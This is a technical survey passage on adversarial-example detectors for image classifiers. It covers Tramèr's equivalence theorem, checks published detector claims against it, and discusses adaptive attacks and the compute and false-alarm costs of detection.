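Tramèr treats the detector and the victim classifier as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every other image within ε of x, either labels it correctly or rejects it. Rejecting x itself counts as a failure, so a system that rejects everything is not robust.

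The new classifier uses this system as a component:

1. Run the system on the input x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the system is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the system accepts x̂, its label is correct by definition. If it rejects x̂, the search is bound to succeed, because the clean original x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may come across some other accepted image x′ first, but the triangle inequality gives

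d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The image x′ therefore lies within ε of x, where the system never gives a wrong label, and its label must be correct too.

A one-pixel image shows why the distance halves. Suppose a clean image of a panda has a brightness of 100 and ε is 8. The system labels values from 97 to 103 "panda", rejects 92 to 96 and 104 to 108, and labels 109 and above "gibbon". If the attacker submits 104, the search extends 4 either side and covers 100 to 108, where every accepted value has the label "panda". If the attacker could submit 106, the search would cover 102 to 110 and might return "gibbon".

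Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two wrong bits but correct only one.

The theorem also covers real systems, which are robust on only some images. If a system fails on a share β of images at distance ε, the new classifier fails on at most the same share at distance ε/2. The new classifier is also at least as accurate on clean images as the original system.

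Conversely, a defender can turn a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 into a detector that is robust at distance ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. If an attacker moves an image by ε, the point halfway between the original and the attacked image lies within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point correctly, so if it gives the attacked image a wrong label, the detector finds the halfway point and rejects the image. But this detector also rejects clean images that lie within ε/2 of a class boundary. If the classifier labels 90% of clean images correctly but only 79% under attacks of size ε/2, the detector accepts and correctly labels only 79% of clean images.

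### What the theorem assumes

"Robust" here applies to every image within the distance limit, including images that no known attack would find, so a detector that catches all PGD examples may still be far from robust.

The distance has to obey the triangle inequality, as the usual norms do. Tramèr points out that the size of an adversarial patch, measured by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't obey it. The converse also needs a point halfway between the two inputs, which exists for L2 and L∞ but not always for L0. For example, if two images differ in three pixels, there is no halfway point because an attacker can only change whole pixels.

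The proof concerns systems that judge one input at a time, so it does not directly apply to the statistical tests that examine a whole batch. The new classifier may search for any length of time, but it gets no extra training data.

### Fourteen published claims

Tramèr uses the theorem to judge whether a detector's reported results are plausible. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in his comparison, trained without additional data, was about 79% accurate under attacks with an L∞ limit of 4/255. A paper that claimed 90% at this limit would face close scrutiny. A claim of 90% at 8/255 for a system that may reject inputs calls for the same scrutiny, because it implies a classifier that reaches 90% at 4/255.

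He applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he estimated the system's robust accuracy with the bound

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error on clean images).

For example, Raghuram and colleagues reported a false positive rate of at most 20% and a miss rate of at most 19% on CIFAR-10, at an L2 distance of 4. With a classifier error of 5%, these rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% at a distance of 2.

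For 12 of the 14 detectors, the reported results implied a classifier better than any then known. The table gives the figures for some of the detectors from earlier sections:

| Detector | Dataset | Distance ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
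| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Roth's noise test | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Late principal components | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

The larger gaps are stronger evidence against the detectors' claims. Better training might close the 7-point gap for kernel density and uncertainty, but closing the 46-point gap for the late principal components would require a major breakthrough. Only the claims for Roth's noise test and a detector by Jha and colleagues did not exceed the results of known classifiers. Those claims could still be false, so this doesn't show that the two detectors are robust.

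Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case. The theorem shows that readers can't take such results as evidence of security against all attacks. It does not contradict designers who claim only to catch FGSM and PGD examples from unaware attackers, because they are not claiming robustness in his sense.

Adaptive tests can also be too weak. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues tested an adaptive attack with an L2 limit of 8.9, and their results imply a robust accuracy of at least 74%. But 8.9 is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. Within that limit, an attacker could often turn a 3 into a genuine 8, which no detector could flag without also rejecting clean digits.

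Certified defences have a mathematical proof of their robustness, so they avoid the problem of weak attacks. Their results agree closely with the theorem. A certified CIFAR-10 classifier by Zhang and colleagues reached 39% at an L∞ limit of 4/255, and a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached 37% at 8/255. At twice these limits, they reached 33% and 32%.

### Could detection still be easier in practice?

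The new classifier's search is too slow to be practical. If each colour value can change by up to 4 levels in either direction, it can take nine values, so a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values has up to 9³⁰⁷² neighbours, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Faster search methods exist, but none is guaranteed to find an accepted image when used with a deep network. A fast robust detector could therefore exist even if no fast robust classifier did.

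Researchers have constructed artificial problems for which learning a robust classifier takes an impractical amount of computation. Tramèr acknowledges that his theorem does not imply that learning a robust detector is also hard for these problems. Results about how much training data robustness requires, or how much it reduces accuracy on clean images, do carry over to detectors.

Tramèr nevertheless doubts that extra computation would help much with ordinary images. The strongest practical defence is adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained this way can reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the training images and still do much worse on attacked versions of new ones, which suggests a shortage of data rather than of computation. Schmidt and colleagues proved for an artificial problem that more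 robustness requires more data, however much computation is available. The classifier in Tramèr's theorem also uses its unlimited computation only to classify images, not to train. Tramèr considers this evidence suggestive but leaves the question open.

Even if his doubts are justified, a detector could still be useful because of the factor of two. The accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 classifier in his comparison fell from 79% at 4/255 to 59% at 10/255. A system with a detector could reach 79% at 8/255 without implying a breakthrough, and that is probably well above the classifier's own accuracy at that limit. The certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues shows that a fast system can come close to such a gain.

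### BEYOND

Some designers of newer detectors run adaptive attacks on their own work. He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, did so for BEYOND, which compares an image with altered copies of itself. BEYOND uses a separate network that has learned, without labels, to produce similar internal representations for different versions of the same picture. A small classifier on top of this network assigns labels. The detector works as follows:

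1. It makes 50 altered copies of the input, for example by shifting the colours or rotating the image.
2. The separate network labels each copy, and the detector counts how many labels match the victim classifier's prediction for the input.
3. The detector compares the representation of the input with that of each copy and counts how many are similar enough.
4. It flags the input if either count is below its threshold.

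Suppose the victim classifier labels two images "gibbon" and the threshold is 30 matching labels out of 50. For a real gibbon, the separate network might label 46 of the altered copies "gibbon". For an attacked panda, it might label only 9 copies "gibbon", because the alterations weaken the perturbation and the attacker aimed it at a different network. BEYOND sets both thresholds using only clean images, so it is unsupervised.

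Against attackers who did not know about BEYOND and had an L∞ limit of 8/255, its detection rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 82.8% for PGD to 93.4% for AutoAttack, at a false positive rate of 5%. On ImageNet, it ranged from 61.1% for FGSM to 89.8% for PGD.

He et al. support BEYOND's design with a mathematical argument. It assumes that an adversarial perturbation changes the separate network's representation far more than random noise does, and that altering the image weakens this effect. The representation of an attacked image should then be unusually far from those of its altered copies. The assumption is reasonable for an attacker who ignores BEYOND, but an attacker who knows about BEYOND would look for perturbations that violate the assumption.

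They argue that an attacker who knows about the two checks faces conflicting requirements, because changing the labels of the altered copies takes a large perturbation while keeping the representations similar takes a small one. To test this, they measured how often the two aims required opposite changes to a pixel, and at one step size the rate was between 49% and 56%. Two unrelated aims would also conflict at about half of the pixels, so this measurement is weak evidence of a special conflict.

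### Adaptive tests by the designers

He and colleagues tested BEYOND on CIFAR-10 with Orthogonal-PGD, an adaptive attack developed for testing detectors. Yun and colleagues used the same attack on their detector from *A Few Large Shifts*, which looks for abrupt changes between layers. The table gives each system's robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier still gets right or the detector flags, at a false positive rate of 5%.

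| System | Who ran the test | L∞ limit 0.01 | L∞ limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEYOND | He and colleagues | 88.4% | 13.8% |
| *A Few Large Shifts* | Yun and colleagues | 75.4% | 33.7% |
| BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier | He and colleagues | 96.3% | 94.5% |

A limit of 0.01 is about 2.5 levels out of 255. Both detectors offer real protection against changes this small, but the attacker succeeds on most images when the limit is 8 levels. Four earlier detectors in the same comparison had a robust accuracy of 0% at the larger limit. Yun and colleagues report exactly the same figures for BEYOND and these four detectors as He and colleagues do, so they probably copied the figures rather than repeating the tests.

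Yun and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on their detector's combined score. At 8/255, robust accuracy fell to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on the attack's settings. Raising the false positive rate to 50% increased robust accuracy to between 68.5% and 74.8%, but a system that rejects half of its clean inputs has few uses.

With an adversarially trained classifier, the same detector kept a robust accuracy of 93.3% to 93.6% at a false positive rate of 5%, counting only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. If the classifier labels 90% of clean images correctly, Tramèr's bound gives an accuracy of roughly 79% over all images. His best classifier has the same accuracy at half the distance, so the result is not implausibly good by his standard.

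BEYOND's 94.5% with an adversarially trained classifier is harder to accept, because the adaptive attack in that test was probably too weak. When He and colleagues tested four such classifiers combined with BEYOND against ordinary AutoAttack, which ignores the detector, they found a robust accuracy of only 81.3% to 84.4%. An attacker who knows about a detector can always use an attack that ignores it, so a strong adaptive attack should never leave the system safer than AutoAttack does. Part of the difference may come from how they counted images that the classifier got wrong before any attack. But even if only images that were originally labelled correctly are counted, the AutoAttack figures rise to about 92%, which is still below 94.5%.

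The AutoAttack test helps separate the contributions of the two defences. The four classifiers alone kept 62% to 66% accuracy, so BEYOND added 17 to 20 percentage points against an attacker unaware of it.

How well a detector appears to withstand an attack can depend on who judges it. One older detector links an input to similar reference examples in a graph and classifies the graph. *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (Abusnaina, 2021) reports performance above 80% under a best-effort white-box attack, but He et al. state that an attacker with full knowledge of the detector can get past it.

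### Attackers with less knowledge

Full knowledge of the detector is the hardest case for a defender, and many real attackers know much less. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) consider black-box attacks the most practical kind in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They describe a study of a commercial system that recognises phishing pages partly by their appearance. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system was unsure about. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, rather than the optimisation methods that dominate the research literature.

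This supports testing detectors against attackers with limited knowledge, but it also raises doubts about which attacks to test. A detector trained to recognise faint pixel noise may not detect that someone has cropped or blurred a logo.

Another test by Yun and colleagues shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They used SimBA, an attack that needs no gradients, with 1,000 queries per image and a limit of 8/255. It reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 5.5%, but robust accuracy with the detector was 97.6%. SimBA used only the classifier's outputs and did nothing to avoid detection. Under the adaptive attack, with the same limit and false positive rate, the detector's robust accuracy was less than a quarter as high.

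A detector can also be useful if it makes attacks harder without stopping them all. Yun and colleagues compared the direction an image has to move to fool the classifier with the direction that lowers one of their detector's two scores. For 99.8% of 1,000 successful PGD examples, the two directions were at least partly opposed, so progress towards one goal tended to undo progress towards the other. This is stronger evidence of a conflict than the measurements for BEYOND. Even so, the attacker succeeded on more than three quarters of the images at 8/255. The extra effort may deter someone who wants to fool a spam filter once, but probably not someone who would gain a lot from a single success.

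### The view in NIST's 2025 report

Vassilev and colleagues cite Tramèr's theorem as showing that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to robust classification, and conclude that detection is about as difficult as any other defence. Their summary omits the factor of two in the distance and the possibly impractical amount of computation, both of which make the theorem weaker evidence against detectors than their report suggests.

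The report names three classes of defence against adversarial examples that have proved resilient, and detection is not one of them. The three are adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which takes the most common prediction over many noisy copies of an input) and formal verification (which proves properties of a network mathematically). All three have drawbacks, including lower accuracy on clean data and heavy computation.

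Vassilev and colleagues still see value in knowing that a model is under attack, because an operator could then respond before harm occurs. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new defence also try to break it, and note that researchers often do this poorly because it is difficult and time-consuming.

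## What detectors cost in computation and false alarms

Even if nobody ever attacks the system, a detector can take time to train, store parameters and reference data, delay each input, and reject clean inputs. A design that reduces one of these burdens often increases another. Feature squeezing, for instance, needs no training but runs the classifier again for every squeezer. NIC avoids these extra runs but has to train and store models for every layer.

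### Training time

Generating the attacked images to train a supervised detector can take longer than training the detector. Each step of an iterative attack needs a forward pass through the victim classifier and a backward pass to compute the gradient. A 100-step attack on 10,000 images therefore takes a million passes of each kind, as many as training the classifier on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 20 epochs (complete rounds through the data). The attacked images are specific to one classifier, so a defender who retrains that classifier should generate them again.

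Unsupervised detectors avoid this work, but most include models that need training. Liu and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 autoencoder for 50 epochs, and Yun and colleagues trained the networks in their recovery test for the same number. NIC is so complex to train that Aldahdooh and colleagues left it out of their grey-box tests. AdvScan doesn't require training a network, but the device's owner has to record the device's power use on about 100 clean inputs from each class. The owner has to repeat the recordings for a new model or device, and may also have to repeat them as the device ages.

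### Work for each input

The table counts the work each detector adds to the classifier's ordinary forward pass. The counts follow from the published algorithms and are not measurements.

| Detector | Extra forward passes | Backward passes | Extra models | Stored data besides the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scene statistics (NSS) | 0 | 0 | 1 support vector machine | None |
| Metzen's network on activations | 0 | 0 | 1 small network | None |
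| Kernel density and dropout uncertainty | 50 | 0 | 1 logistic regression | Last-layer activations of the training images |
| LID | 0 | 0 | 1 logistic regression | Activations of 100 images at every layer |
| Mahalanobis, full method | 1 per layer measured | 1 per layer measured | 1 logistic regression | Class averages and a covariance matrix for each layer |
| NNIF | 0 | 1, plus Hessian calculations | 1 logistic regression | Training images and their activations |
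| Roth's noise test | 1 per noisy copy | 0 | None | Three numbers for each pair of classes |
| GraN | 1 | 1 | 1 logistic regression | None |
| Feature squeezing | 1 per squeezer | 0 | None | None |
| MagNet, comparing predictions | 1 per autoencoder | 0 | 1 or more autoencoders | None |
| EPS-AD | 0 | 0 | 1 diffusion model, run at every noise level | EPS vectors of clean images |
| NIC | 0 | 0 | About 3 small models per layer | None |
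| Recovery and logit-layer tests | 1 per transformation | 0 | 1 small network per layer checked | Scores of clean images |
| BEYOND | 0 | 0 | 1 separate network, run 51 times | None |

A backward pass usually takes as much computation as one or two forward passes, so GraN needs three to four times as much as the classifier alone. More passes do not always increase the delay proportionally, because a graphics processor can handle 50 copies of a small image at once. A microcontroller has to process them one after another.

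A detector that needs no extra passes can still be slow. LID compares the input with 100 reference images at every layer, and computing NNIF's influence functions probably takes much longer.

### How the count compares with published rankings

Aldahdooh and colleagues estimated the costs of their eight detectors on a scale of low, middle and high. Their text describes the costs as follows:

| Detector | Training | Storage | Delay |
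|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and dropout uncertainty | Time-consuming | Very small | Very small |
| LID | More time-consuming | Very small | Very small |
| NSS | Middle | Very small | None |
| Feature squeezing | Very low | None | Middle |
| MagNet | Middle | Middle | Small |
| DNR | High | High | None |
| SFAD | Middle | High | None |
| NIC | High | High | High |

The "very small" delay for dropout uncertainty is hard to accept, since the method runs the network 50 times. Feature squeezing is ranked higher for delay, even though it needs only two or three extra runs. The estimate could be right for a network that uses dropout only near the output, because the detector would need to repeat only the last layers. If the network uses dropout throughout, the detector has to repeat almost the whole computation.

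The survey also ranks kernel density and LID too low for storage. It counts only the logistic regression's parameters, but both detectors need reference activations as well. For CIFAR-10, kernel density on a layer with 512 activations stores 50,000 × 512 numbers, or about 100 MB at four bytes each. Elsewhere, the survey gives LID as an example of a detector that needs extra storage.

DNR and SFAD add some delay, though it may be short, because they read the classifier's last few layers and then pass the results to a further classifier. They are ranked "none" for delay because they can work in parallel with the classifier, but they can't finish at the same time as it does. That rank fits NSS better, because NSS needs only the image and can start immediately. Even so, a device with a single processor would have to run NSS and the classifier one after the other.

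The survey's figures for NIC come from the original paper by Ma and colleagues. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer network for ImageNet, NIC increased the running time by up to 28% and wrongly flagged 14.6% of clean images, which is the more serious drawback. If the classifier takes 10 milliseconds, NIC adds at most 2.8 milliseconds. An extra pass through the classifier, as in feature squeezing, would add about 10 milliseconds if the passes ran in sequence, so NIC's "high" rank for delay looks too harsh next to the "middle" rank for feature squeezing.

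Liu and colleagues use the same three-level scale and rank their own detector low for delay and MagNet in the middle. Both detectors run an autoencoder, and run the classifier again when they compare predictions, so the number of runs doesn't explain the different ranks.

### Measured time and memory

Yun and colleagues compared costs for their CIFAR-10 victim classifier, which has 1.73 million parameters. They counted arithmetic operations and parameters rather than seconds:

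| Detector | Operations per input | Parameters | Parameters relative to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent neighborhood graph | 0.286 billion | 8.33 million | 4.8 times |
| BEYOND | 0.715 billion | 20.62 million | 11.9 times |
| Recovery and logit-layer tests | 0.491 billion | 2.59 million | 1.5 times |

Their detector is the smallest of the three, but it still has more parameters than the classifier it protects. Much smaller versions can work. On CIFAR-100, a version with 0.42 million parameters had an AUROC of 0.996 against PGD, compared with 0.998 for one with 5.16 million. Reducing the size lowered the AUROC more when the detector protected MobileNet, a network designed for phones, from 0.974 with 1.54 million parameters to 0.877 with 0.06 million.

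The published operation count for BEYOND is too low for a detector that examines 50 altered copies of the input. A network uses nearly every parameter at least once per pass, so running 20.62 million parameters on the input and 50 copies takes more than a billion operations. The published count probably covers a single pass, in which case the detector performs many times more operations than reported.

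Yun and colleagues also calculated the storage needed by detectors that keep reference images. At 1,024 numbers per image, 40,000 images require 41 million numbers, about 24 times the victim model's parameter count. If the detector also keeps a table recording whether each pair of images are neighbours, it needs another 1.6 billion numbers. They call this a minimum, but a detector could avoid nearly all of the table's storage by listing only each image's nearest neighbours.

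The detector by Liu and colleagues takes up only 503 KB but needs 0.197 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, on hardware they do not name. The isolation forest takes 0.0003 seconds of that, and the autoencoder and the comparison of predictions take the rest. That is very slow for an autoencoder with three small convolutional layers, so most of the time may go to starting the software separately for each image.

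Paul and Zuzak timed AdvScan on two microcontrollers, the STM32F303RC (with an Arm Cortex-M4 processor) and the STM32L562RE (Cortex-M33). The classifier took 0.96 milliseconds alone and about 2.6 milliseconds with detection, so AdvScan added about 1.6 milliseconds. The classifier's time is surprisingly short for a 20-layer residual network, which needs roughly 40 million multiplications for a CIFAR-10 image, because the STM32F303RC runs at no more than 72 million cycles per second. The measurement therefore probably covers a single layer or the smallest of the three networks. An extra 1.6 milliseconds would be small compared with the residual network's full running time.

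If a second chip does the analysis, the device first has to send it a 10 KB recording. The calculated total delay is then 13 milliseconds over a fast connection (SPI) and 871 milliseconds over a slow one (UART). The device can withhold its answer until the check is complete, or answer at once and raise the alarm later. Answering at once adds almost no delay, but it lets a wrong answer caused by an attack take effect for a short time before the alarm.

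### Larger images and more classes

An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image, and the number of activations also grows. The first layer of ResNet-50 alone produces about 800,000 activations per image, so storing them for LID's 100 reference images takes about 320 MB. Kernel density would need about 10 GB to store 2,048 activations for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Feature squeezing and GraN store no reference data, so they need more computation only when the classifier does.

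A larger number of classes causes other problems:

- With 1,000 classes, about nine in ten of LID's random batches contain no image of the class that the network predicts.
- AdvScan stores a template for every class. At 10 KB each, 1,000 templates take up 10 MB, which is too much for a typical microcontroller.
- Roth's noise test compares the predicted class with every other class, and each comparison can cause a false alarm. If the shifts followed independent bell curves, a threshold of three standard deviations would flag about 1% of clean images with ten classes and 74% with 1,000. The thresholds therefore have to be higher on ImageNet, where Roth and colleagues did keep the false positive rate below 2%.

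Few detectors have results on the full ImageNet dataset. The original papers on dropout uncertainty, the Mahalanobis distance, NNIF, GraN and MagNet tested attacks only on images of 32 × 32 pixels or smaller. Aldahdooh and colleagues expect SFAD to do well on ImageNet but tested it only on smaller images.

Existing results are mixed. According to the survey, LID detected 82% of attacks on ImageNet with a false positive rate of about 14.5%, and NSS detected 84% of CW examples with a rate of 6.2%. In tests by Yun and colleagues on ImageNet, LID had an AUROC of 0.992 against FGSM but only 0.588 against CW, although its training included both attacks. Yun and colleagues left AutoAttack out of their ImageNet comparison with older detectors because they lacked the memory and computing resources.

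### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% checks a million inputs. Those inputs contain 100 attacks and 999,900 clean inputs. The detector raises 95 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are real. A person who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 835 hours to review them all and find the 95 attacks.

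If p is the share of attacks among the inputs, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of real alarms is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

The table shows how this share changes with f if the detection rate stays at 95%:

| False positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
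| 0.0095% | 95 | 50% |

In practice, lowering a detector's false positive rate also lowers its detection rate. When Yun and colleagues lowered their detector's false positive rate from 5% to 1%, its detection rate for FGSM attacks fell from 86.8% to 57.7%. At the 1% rate, it would find 58 of the 100 attacks in the example, and only 0.6% of its alarms would be real.

For half the alarms to be real, the detector can wrongly flag only about one clean input in 10,500. Most published tests are too small to show such a low rate. A detector that flags none of n clean inputs could still have a false positive rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In the benchmark by Aldahdooh and colleagues, kernel density and dropout uncertainty raised no false alarms in one PGD test on CIFAR-10, which used at most 3,000 clean images. Their false positive rates could therefore be as high as 0.1%, ten times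 the rate required. NSS raised no false alarms on MNIST's 10,000 test images, so its rate could be as high as 0.03%.

AdvScan comes closest to the target. It raised no false alarms, and its p-value threshold should produce only ten false alarms per million clean inputs. Demonstrating a rate of 0.0095% takes about 31,600 clean inputs without a false alarm, but Paul and Zuzak do not say how many of their 318,400 tests used clean inputs. Their abstract gives a detection rate of 99.984%. With 40 missed attacks, that rate would imply about 250,000 attacked inputs and 68,000 clean ones. This inference is uncertain because 99.984% is also the overall accuracy on one of the two devices.

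The p-value also depends on the extreme tail of a bell curve that AdvScan fits to about 100 recordings per class, which is too few to show how often a one-in-100,000 event occurs. Because of this and the unclear description of the t-test, the result is promising but unproven.

Setting such a strict threshold also takes a lot of clean data. With n clean images, the procedure used by Yun and colleagues can't guarantee a false positive rate below 1/(n + 1) unless it flags nothing. Their 5,000 images allow a rate as low as 0.02%, and a rate of 0.0095% would take about 10,500 images. Having too few images also makes the actual rate unpredictable. With a target of 5% and 100 images, the rate on new images exceeded 8.3% in about one trial in 20.

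Changes in the clean inputs can also push the false-alarm rate far above its target. With a threshold set for a 5% rate, one detector flagged 6.5% of blurred images, 35% of images with random noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of image returned all three rates to about 5%, but a threshold high enough to let pixelated images through will also let more attacks through.

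An operator could run two detectors in sequence and raise an alarm only if both flag the input. If each has a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 0.01%, close to the target. The second detector can be slow because it runs on only about 1% of inputs. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since an unusual photograph may trigger both. An attacker also needs to evade only one detector. If each catches 95% of attacks independently, the pair catches about 90%.

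Whether false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much harm a successful attack does. The classifier used by Yun and colleagues was 92.49% accurate on clean images and 25.75% accurate under FGSM. With a detector added at a false positive rate of 1%, the two together classified 91.77% of clean images correctly and either detected or correctly classified 71.43% of attacked ones. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, the detector would prevent about 46 successful attacks per million inputs and reject about 7,200 correct answers. It would therefore be worth using only if a successful attack did at least 160 times as much harm as the rejection of a correct answer.
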